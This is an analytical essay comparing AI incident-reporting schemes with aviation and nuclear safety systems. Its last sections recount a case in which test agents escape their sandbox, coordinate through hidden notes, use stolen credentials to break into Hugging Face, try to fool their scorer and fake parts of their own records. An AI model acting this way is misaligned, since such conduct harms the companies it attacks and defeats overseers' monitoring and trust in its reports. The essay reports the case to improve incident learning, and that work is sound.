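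New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The short deadline will give the state earlier warning, but developers will often have to report before anyone knows the cause. These early reports will not contain much that an engineer can use unless developers update them.

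Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether a short incident report left out something important. Other developers would benefit only if the auditor could share the missing information with them.

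The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reports under the code should explain the chain of events and the root cause, which is much closer to what an engineer needs than an annual total. But as GovAI points out, the EU doesn't require developers to share their lessons routinely or submit to an independent investigation. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but other developers had no right to learn what it had reported.

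H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor describes it as voluntary at first and says it defines many terms, including accidents, failures, hazards and misuse. Broad definitions could cover events like Bellmoor's, but a duty or invitation to report doesn't itself protect the reporter from liability, and McGregor mentions no liability shield in the bill. Agreeing on definitions may also take time, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

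### The case for and against immunity

GovAI recommends testing safe harbors to get candid, early reports. It notes that several places already require reporting, yet the public learned about recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, developers' voluntary disclosures and companies that rogue agents had attacked. A regulator can fine Bellmoor for filing no report, but would find it much harder to fine the company for leaving out a cause that only Bellmoor knows about. Legal protection could give Bellmoor a reason to include that cause.

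The brief combines this proposal with new duties for developers. They would have to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, fix the failures and, in serious cases, accept an independent investigation. Investigators could check whether a company's protected report was honest. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from another research organization, also paired a liability safe harbor with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

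Immunity could also protect negligence. Suppose Bellmoor can spend $60,000 on a safeguard that prevents an accident with a 10% chance of costing a customer $1 million. If Bellmoor has to pay for any such accident, its expected liability is $100,000, so it buys the safeguard. If reporting lets it escape liability half of the time, its expected liability falls to $50,000 and it no longer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. Customers would then bear more risk, and even a very good report wouldn't restore the data they lost in an accident.

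This is a strong objection to immunity for the incident itself, but it applies only weakly to immunity for sharing information about the incident. The 2015 act doesn't stop a victim from suing over a breach, so companies still have the same reason to prevent one.

A privilege for the report falls between the two. Bellmoor would remain liable for the deletion, but Quillmere might have trouble proving its case. An injured patient can ask another doctor to read her medical records, but even if Quillmere got the agent's trace, it might be unable to interpret it without Bellmoor's model and software. If the engineers' analysis was the only document to mention the 50-line limit, Quillmere might never learn about the limit. Copying the hospital rule exactly could therefore leave victims of AI accidents worse off than injured patients.

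A privilege harms victims less if the documents it protects would not otherwise exist. Suppose companies write frank analyses of 20 out of 100 incidents without a privilege, and 60 with one. Victims lose access to 20 documents, and engineers at other companies could gain 40 new ones. But if companies would have written 55 anyway, victims lose access to 55 and engineers could gain only five. McGregor argues that companies avoid writing down harms, which suggests the first case is closer to the truth, but he gives no figures.

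A limited privilege could reduce the harm to victims. The law could require developers to keep the complete trace and give it to anyone who sues, along with enough information about the surrounding software to interpret it. A court could also appoint an expert to rerun the agent in private. The privilege could exclude deliberate wrongdoing. According to TinyFish, American aviation regulators make a similar distinction, waiving fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days but not for crimes.

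A pilot could test how much legal protection matters if it measured more than the number of reports. Independent engineers could read the reports without knowing which were legally protected and list the repairs each one would let them make. Investigators could also record how often a protected report revealed a cause the developer had left out of its mandatory report. If the number of reports rose but they stayed as vague as the clinic's three sentences, the safe harbor would have protected companies without helping other developers much.

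### Details that would remain secret

Even a strong safe harbor removes only some of the reasons for cutting a detail. If Bellmoor had immunity for sharing and a privilege for its analysis, it would still have other reasons to remove some details.

| Detail | Remaining reason to remove it |
|---|---|
| Nobody was reading the alerts | Embarrassment, if readers can identify Bellmoor |
| The 50-line limit | Very little |
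| The exact system prompt | Competitors could copy it |
| The model's name | Customers might switch to another model |
| Quillmere's name | Quillmere's contract and reputation |

Legal protection would therefore help most with restoring admissions of fault, such as the lack of night staff and the account with too much access. These are among the details other companies most need, and a report can describe them without naming anyone. Legal protection would help less with restoring names and quotations, because the risks they create are mostly commercial.

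If a legally protected report reaches the press, customers may lose trust in the company and leave, even though nobody can sue over the report. A rival that learns how Bellmoor's agent works can also use the idea without copying anything the law recognizes as a trade secret. Restricting who can read the report helps with both problems, but Bellmoor would most want to exclude the rivals who could learn the most from it.

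American legal protection may also not hold abroad. If the deletion harmed Quillmere's German subsidiary, a German court wouldn't have to recognize an American privilege, and European regulators could ask for the analysis under their own laws. Bellmoor could lower the risk by sharing the full report only with American companies, but European developers would then get only the sanitized version.

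## Intermediaries that take the full report and publish the lesson

Bellmoor could also give its full report to a trusted intermediary, which would write the version for everyone else. The intermediary could question Bellmoor's engineers, compare the accident with similar ones, and consider other companies' needs when deciding what to remove. The best-known intermediary is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

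### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that the airline had also told the FAA. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

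The FAA opened its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency that punishes pilots couldn't also receive reports of their own mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the program and received about 400 reports a month. But the new arrangement also gave immunity to people who reported, so the increase can't all be attributed to the change of recipient.

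### From the form to the database

Suppose a pilot strays into airspace without the permission she needed. She fills in a form, which takes about half an hour. The identity strip at the top contains her name and address, and the rest describes what happened. Many people now report to their employer instead, and the employer passes it on. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the system's paperwork approval, projects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines.

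Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are pilots, both active and retired, along with retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them also work for the FAA or an airline. They combine reports of the same event into one record, which recipients of anonymous reports usually can't do.

Some reports leave the system at this point. If the pilot describes an accident, NASA sends her report, with her name still on it, to the accident investigators and the FAA, and it sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice (FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021)). If she describes an urgent hazard, the analysts send a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

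An analyst can also call the pilot to clear up anything she left vague, and NASA adds her answers to the record. NASA then stamps the identity strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, so nobody can call her again.

The analysts remove everything else that could directly or indirectly identify her. They code the event using standard categories, check the coding and add the record to a public database. NASA then destroys the original report.

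NASA keeps a broad category for every report, but less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, which accompany the regulator's copy of the data. AOPA put the share online at about 7%. NASA also reprints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report received.

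### How the waiver works without names

The returned strip lets the FAA reward a pilot for reporting without reading her report. If she broke a rule unintentionally, she can avoid a fine or the suspension of her license by using the strip to prove that she reported it within 10 days. She must also have had no violations in the previous five years, and the event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA may still find that she broke the rule, but only by using evidence from sources other than her report.

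An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. The intermediary would give Bellmoor a dated receipt, and the regulator would reduce a fine if Bellmoor presented the receipt. Bellmoor could try to earn it with three vague sentences, so the intermediary should withhold it until Bellmoor has answered its analysts' questions.

People also report for reasons other than the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of ASRS reports have nothing to do with broken rules. The reports come from individuals rather than businesses, so a pilot can describe a confusing procedure that her airline would rather not discuss. An AI scheme that accepts reports only from companies will receive what their lawyers approve. Letting engineers report directly would help, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators.

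### What a published report keeps

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of CALLBACK, includes a report from a government pilot who was circling at 4,000 feet at night in a small Cessna. Air traffic control had just told the crew to change radio frequency. About 30 seconds after they checked in, a cockpit alert warned them of another aircraft at their altitude, and they saw a Boeing 747 about a mile away. The Cessna climbed, and the two aircraft crossed with an estimated 400 to 500 feet of vertical separation and almost no horizontal separation. The pilot lists six contributing factors, including a late frequency change that left no time to learn about nearby traffic and the crew's failure to make full use of their traffic display.

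The published version replaces the three airports' names with ZZZ, ZZZ1 and ZZZ2, masks the radio frequency and the runway, and gives no date. Readers still get the aircraft types, the altitudes, the order of events and the crew's admission, which are the details another crew or a controller would learn from. Someone might still identify the flight by searching flight-tracking archives for a Cessna that circled close to a 747, but without a place or a date the search would take a long time.

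Other reports in the same issue keep some place names. A controller describes a jet approaching runway 19 at Teterboro, New Jersey, on a collision course with an aircraft flying by sight, and begs "any entity that cares about safety" to review the approach. The appeal would have been pointless if ZZZ had replaced Teterboro. A pilot names the Tampa airspace he entered by mistake, but his destination airport appears as ZZZ. NASA doesn't explain these choices, but they fit the rule suggested earlier for the storage tool in Bellmoor's accident, which is to keep a name if the hazard belongs to the thing named and remove it if it mainly points to the reporter.

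Until 1995, NASA's database left out the make and model of the aircraft, according to FAA notes for users. Researchers therefore can't use these records to find out whether a certain cockpit design confused pilots in 1990, and NASA can't add the make and model now because it destroyed the original reports.

### What the system gives up

Destroying the originals protects pilots from leaks and court orders, but if a researcher notices a pattern five years later, nobody can ask the pilots what they remember. An airline that forwarded a report may still have its own copy, but no one can trace the number on NASA's record back to the person who filed the report.

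NASA also doesn't check whether the reports are true, and nobody investigates them unless they lead to alerts. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. An intermediary for AI incidents could do better if it received the agent's trace and compared the engineers' explanation with what the agent did.

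The reports can't show how often anything happens. Many people never report, and some groups report much more readily than others. If an airline whose staff write 3,000 reports a year starts forwarding them to NASA, the total rises by 3,000 even though flying is no more dangerous. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. A regulator who wants to count AI incidents would need a different system, perhaps with compulsory reporting of a few simple facts.

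ASRS also draws on a large pool of reporters, an advantage that no sharing body for frontier developers can have. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports, including 5,792 from airline and air taxi pilots, so one pilot's mistake is hard to pick out.

### Keeping the details and restricting the readers

The American nuclear industry took a different approach when the companies that ran its plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. As with the TWA crash, there had been a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators about the state of the reactor. The operators at Three Mile Island faced much the same problem 18 months later, and nobody had passed on the lesson in a form they could use.

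INPO inspects its members' plants, collects their reports of problems and tells the other members what to change. Members can learn which plant had the problem and ask its engineers follow-up questions, an option that ASRS gives up. The public sees very little of this information. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold INPO reports requested by a public-interest group.

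This openness among members is easier for nuclear operators than it would be for AI developers. Most nuclear operators serve different regions and don't compete for customers, and they know that a serious accident at one plant could shut down the others. Frontier developers may also fear the public reaction to an accident, but they sell competing products.

Aviation authorities in the European Union give different readers different levels of access to occurrence reports. Under Regulation 376/2014, national authorities send the reports, without personal details, to a central repository. Safety regulators and accident investigators can search all of it. Airlines, manufacturers and others must request information, and they normally get details only about their own equipment or operations, and aggregated or anonymized information about everyone else's. A manufacturer can use this to check a part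 it already suspects, but it will have more trouble discovering that another company's part fails in the same way.

### AI schemes before SAFE

The table applies the same questions to the schemes for AI. Most are too new or too private for outsiders to judge by their results.

| Scheme | Who would see the full report | Who would sanitize it | What others would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched in 2024 | MITRE | MITRE | Anonymized data for approved members |
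| Frontier Model Forum agreement, announced in 2025 | Not public | Not public | Information shared among member companies |
| US government's AI sharing center, planned | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Singapore's cross-border pilot, proposed in 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted in 2026 | SAFE | SAFE, plus the company for its own public report | Tests, detection rules and advice |

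MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, comes closest to NASA's role. Anyone can send it a report of an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE considers the sender's organization for membership in the group that receives the anonymized data (MITRE, 2024). This gives companies a reason to contribute that CISA's indicator feed doesn't, though a company could try to gain membership with a report that contains very little detail.

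The information MITRE collects suits attacks better than accidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The format is based on STIX, the standard for cyber indicators. Bellmoor would have to leave the attacker blank, and the list has no obvious place for the instruction to avoid asking questions.

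In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Christina Liaghati of MITRE says the form has few required fields to make reports easy to submit. That is sensible if someone then calls the reporter to fill the gaps, as NASA's analysts can. Neither MITRE nor Colter and colleagues describe such a call in their accounts of the launch.

MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. One describes an attack on Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers. Ray did not check whether users were authorized to start jobs, and attackers used this gap to steal data and computing power for seven months. The case study rightly names Ray and the faulty component, because other users need to check their own systems. But security researchers had already made the attack public, so the case study doesn't show how much detail MITRE would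 publish from a confidential report.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Like INPO's approach, the agreement relies on a small group of readers who understand the technical details. But the members are also rivals, and outsiders can't tell whether they have exchanged detailed accounts of failures or only general warnings.

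In October 2026 Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report across borders serious failures, including those that did no harm. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would first agree on categories and which details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks but set no timetable, and they didn't say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

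Because there are so many users, one can describe its accident in detail and remain hard to identify, as the earlier calculation showed for a business among 4,000. A user can also name the model, which a developer would be reluctant to do. But users rarely have the system prompt or the full trace, so an intermediary would still need the developer's help to find the cause. Wong also wants any exchange to respect legitimate commercial sensitivities, which could mean removing the model's name.

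### What SAFE would collect

SAFE is the most detailed of the proposals. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced it on 4 August as a draft for public comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology organizations. Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permissions, credentials and records of the identities involved. They would also have to meet the deadlines below, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported.

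| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

These deadlines balance speed and detail fairly well. Those in immediate danger hear first, and the four-day report can be incomplete because more must follow. Under the draft, a company whose agent attacked a real system would have to report it even if the agent had mistaken the system for a simulation.

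SAFE's backers compare it with ASRS, but the comparison is loose. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as "designed to analyze and respond to flight accidents", although NASA passes accident reports to other agencies. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Accident investigators use flight recorders, while ASRS relies on what people remember and choose to write down. SAFE would combine the evidence of an accident investigation with the confidentiality of ASRS.

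Engineers would probably learn more from this hybrid than from ASRS, because a trace can show that the reporter's explanation is wrong. The hybrid is also riskier for members, because SAFE would require companies to keep the evidence without a formal safe harbor, whereas NASA destroys its originals and the FAA waives penalties.

Another problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models attacked other companies in the incidents that prompted the proposal, did not belong to the alliance in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, was a member. SAFE might therefore hear about the next such incident only from the victim. The logs would show what the agent did to the victim's servers, but the developer would still have the reasoning text and the instructions.

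In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. Under the draft's promising publication plans, SAFE could release reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings instead of accounts of particular incidents. A test like Bellmoor's mock server need not reveal whose agent failed first. Accidents that depend on unread alerts or a vague request are harder to turn into tests, so SAFE would also need to publish some accounts.

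### Who decides what is safe to publish

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, once reported himself to ASRS after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He thought he had permission to enter an area he had been told to stay out of. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he supports SAFE but argues that it lacks a public body like NASA at its center. Participating organizations would run it, and governments could only observe.

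His sharper objection is to the draft's publication rule, under which a company publishes when appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative limits. Accascina asks who would be safe if the company stayed silent, since its customers might still be exposed. He thinks the company should be able to correct errors and point out specific dangers, but "should not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe". He wants reports to be confidential and lessons public by default, with any exception narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time.

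He is right about the incentive. Bellmoor's admission that nobody was reading its alerts is embarrassing, and for a few days it is also a real security risk. If Bellmoor alone decides, it can keep calling the admission a risk long after it has hired night staff. But the company knows things an outsider doesn't, such as whether customers have installed a repair, and an intermediary that ignored its warnings could expose customers to attack. The intermediary should therefore hear the company's reasons, make the decision itself and set the review date suggested earlier.

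Justin Philip Flores raised another difficulty in a comment on the article. Air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake even if she doesn't report it, so a pilot who suspects someone saw hers has a good reason to report it within 10 days. The public learns about an AI developer's failure only when the developer or a victim discloses it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company that expects nobody to find out about a failure has little reason to add it to the record. Customer reports or audits of developers' logs would make it riskier for developers to stay silent.

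### One version for everyone, or several

When everyone gets the same sanitized report, it has to be safe for the most dangerous reader to see. If Bellmoor withholds its system prompt to keep it from a rival, no outside engineer sees it either. With tiered access, an intermediary gives different readers different amounts of detail, so one reader's bad intentions don't limit what everyone else learns.

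Confidential sharing becomes riskier as the number of readers grows. If each of n organizations independently has a chance q of leaking a report, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is:

> 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 2%, the results are:

| Organizations that read the full report | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 120 | 91% |

The 2% figure is invented, but the pattern explains why an intermediary is useful. Sending the full report to one body is much safer than sending it to all 120 or so organizations behind SAFE, even if each is quite reliable. The pattern also suggests that only the intermediary should hold the complete trace.

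For Bellmoor's accident, a workable division might look like this.

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The intermediary | The full report and the trace |
| Businesses that use Lark 4.2 | An immediate warning that names the model |
| Vetted engineers who run similar agents | The mock server and a detailed order of events |
| Everyone else | The light version of the report |

However, the intermediary has to check what a reader could learn from all the versions together. A warning about Lark 4.2 sent to thousands of customers will soon be public, and anyone who reads it beside the light version can guess that both concern Bellmoor. The intermediary might then have to delay the public version, or accept that the developer's name will come out because customers need the warning more than Bellmoor needs secrecy.

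Restricted access also leaves out people who need the details. Small companies and volunteers build agents with models that anyone can download, and few of them will belong to a sharing body. Accascina warns that these developers would keep making mistakes that members already understand. The inner group could become an excuse for publishing very little, as INPO's critics might say of its reports. Producing separate versions also costs money, as CISA found with its service for classified indicators.

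No experiment has compared tiered access with a single version, and INPO and ASRS differ in so many ways that the success of either proves little about the other. But an earlier NASA project shows the trouble with offering only a redacted version. NASA surveyed pilots to measure how often safety problems occurred, which ASRS can't do, and released only redacted data to protect the pilots who had answered. A National Academies committee devoted a chapter, *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations*, to the shortcomings of those data. Congress's auditors at GAO shared NASA's concern for confidentiality but pointed out in *Aviation Safety* that other agencies had found ways to give sensitive data to appropriate researchers.

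Tiered access is therefore the better choice for AI incidents, provided the public version stays about as detailed as Bellmoor's light one. Although a regulator who only counts incidents would gain little from tiered access, an engineer or researcher could gain a lot, especially if the intermediary keeps the full reports for several years and is legally protected from having to hand them over in court.

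Outsiders wouldn't always need to read those reports. NASA's staff had answered 7,632 requests to search their database by the end of 2023, and they can analyze an urgent question for a government agency within two to ten business days. An AI intermediary that kept the original reports could offer a similar service. A hospital engineer could ask whether any agent had searched for a password after a permission error, and the analysts could tell her what triggered this and what stopped it, without revealing that it happened at Harrow Lane Clinics.

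## What successive accounts of two AI incidents let readers learn

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through a flaw in a software service, coordinated by leaving each other messages, and used other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. Over the next six weeks the two companies and a team of outside investigators gave increasingly detailed accounts of the event, so we can compare what each one let readers do.

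In a second series of incidents, OpenAI's agents misused public websites. Outsiders discovered much of that activity without any report from the developer.

### The victim's notice

Hugging Face published the earliest account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had entered through a malicious dataset, moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had closed the vulnerability, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It didn't know whose agents they were. It thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download, but both guesses were wrong.

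In its notice, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do at once. Defenders elsewhere learned to examine how their own systems process uploaded datasets. They also learned to keep a capable model on their own computers, because commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack. But the notice included no indicators that they could search for in their logs, although Hugging Face had extracted some from more than 17,000 recorded events.

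Engineers at AI developers had no reason to suspect that their own tests were involved in the breach, and a regulator would have recorded an attack by an unknown outsider. The press also took it for an outside attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) compared it with earlier attacks in which people had used AI to write code or phishing emails.

OpenAI didn't recognize the event either. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the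 agents' account at that service and the name of an OpenAI server.

These indicators connected the two investigations, but the public notice included none of them. Publishing them would have been unwise, since credentials are secret and naming a server could have led readers to accuse its owner too early. Hugging Face could still have contacted the owner privately. If its investigators already had the name by 16 July, a message might have alerted OpenAI three days sooner, before the agents seized further control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

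### The developer's first account

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agents responsible had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both with safeguards weakened so that the test would show their full ability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's earlier account as "the victim's view" and OpenAI's as supplying the part that Hugging Face couldn't.

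From OpenAI's account, an engineer could learn that agents might escape from a test environment through the software that installs packages for them, and she could check her own setup. A regulator could now classify the event as both a developer's failure to contain its models and an intrusion at Hugging Face. A defender learned less, because OpenAI didn't name the software. OpenAI also left out the date of the attack, the number of agents and the fact that they had been communicating.

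Some of the vaguer statements were misleading. "Pre-release" suggested a product about to go on sale, but a week later OpenAI explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also wrote, correctly, that its own security team had discovered the activity, but it gave no dates, so readers couldn't tell that the alert came six days after the agents' last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

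Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, but readers could already work out the approximate date from Hugging Face's notice of Thursday 16 July. The notice mentioned detecting the intrusion "earlier this week" and movement "over a weekend", which points to 11 and 12 July. The vague wording still left defenders unsure how far back to search.

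### The forensic timeline and seven bullet points

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two. The timeline was 23 printed pages long and dated the attack to 9–13 July. It covered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write it pointed out that the agent had only simulated its destructive commands to the cloud service, which suggested it wasn't trying to cause damage.

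Defenders quickly used this account. Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage of the attack to rules its customers could switch on. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* added an analysis of more than 500 files the agent had left in public repositories. Both companies sell security products, so their posts are weak evidence that the rules would have stopped the attack. The posts do show that other defenders could turn the timeline into specific checks, which they couldn't do with the 16 July notice.

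The timeline gave only the function of the software through which the agents had escaped. OpenAI's bullet points named it as Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. This let the software developer Simon Willison link, on 28 July, to the release notes for a new version, which listed eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). Anyone who ran Artifactory now had a fix to install. Temporary secrecy about a widely used tool should work as it did here. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the name on 21 July, when it was still working with the vendor on a fix, and it supplied the name a week later.

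Names can also harm companies that did nothing wrong. The agents had used a program running on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack. On 29 July Hugging Face had to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal itself, and that one of Modal's customers had left the program open to the internet. In August OpenAI withheld the name of another affected service, calling it "Organization 1". OpenAI had found no damage there beyond the use of one customer's account, so most readers lost little by not knowing the name, and the service avoided a similar misunderstanding.

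### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, published theirs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages, respectively.

OpenAI now described what had happened before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using Artifactory to communicate during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took that copy of Artifactory offline and blocked the paths they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.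 The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

An engineer would draw different lessons from the August report than from the July post. In July OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment" and an unknown flaw in another company's software, so the obvious response was to install better software. The August report suggests setting a rule for when an alert must stop a test, and making sure the right people hear about it. OpenAI had full access to the evidence from June and early July and still didn't prevent the attack, so useful signal can evidently get lost inside one company without any sanitization.

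From the August report, a regulator could learn that what had seemed an isolated surprise was the last of several warnings. She could also learn how much time passed between the attack and its discovery. In California, she would have had to read the report as a member of the public because the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

Forlini found that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the messages it had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) partly filled this gap in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which quoted many messages and gave a functional description of the prompt. The prompt told agents to use one particular weakness in each target and warned that any other approach would fail.

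### How the motive changed

OpenAI had written on 21 July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues used the agents' messages and reasoning text to reach a different conclusion. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found each answer and reject any reached in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

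The agents were interested in cheating because many of the tasks were very hard or couldn't be solved as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into using the intended weakness. Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%.

| Understood motive | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|
| Steal the solutions | Keep solutions away from any server that agents might reach |
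| Fool the scorer | Remove impossible tasks, and explain how scoring works |

A developer that read only the July post might have secured its answer key but still given hundreds of agents impossible tasks. Securing the key and removing the impossible tasks are both sensible, but hiding the answers wouldn't have deterred agents that already had them.

The new explanation is better supported but still uncertain. OpenAI's August report says that agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, so some may have been looking for them. Reasoning text can also differ from the process that produced an agent's actions, as Ezell and colleagues warned.

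### Three visits and more complete data

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data. Their findings changed as OpenAI gave them more transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity | What the investigators could conclude |
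|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | How agents reasoned about rules, and what kinds of messages they sent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% | About 1,200 agents had used the message board, 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own records |

The early transcripts were also a skewed sample. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, which probably favored agents that attacked Hugging Face over those that spent their time on the scorer. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the message board. Wijk and colleagues could then follow messages from writer to reader and reconstruct the agents' joint projects.

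More context also corrected small mistakes. The investigators had thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. During the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others.

They measured how complete their data was by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. In August's final set, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. If the transcripts had included the agents behind only 95% of all messages, a sample would produce at least 99 matches about 4% of the time, so they reasonably concluded that the true share was higher. The same check on the earlier set had shown that most of the evidence was missing. An intermediary that receives a company's logs could use this method to check whether the company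 has sent all of them.

### What OpenAI could redact

Under the agreement, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 of these quotations to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood. Readers can therefore tell which passages are paraphrased and which parts of a paraphrase are uncertain. The investigators left out one passage because a paraphrase would have sounded more precise than their understanding of it.

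Most of the marked redactions seem to matter little to a defender. They include parts of some agents' names, the exact length of transcripts, and details of how the investigators estimated missing activity. One calculation suggested that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't check the correction.

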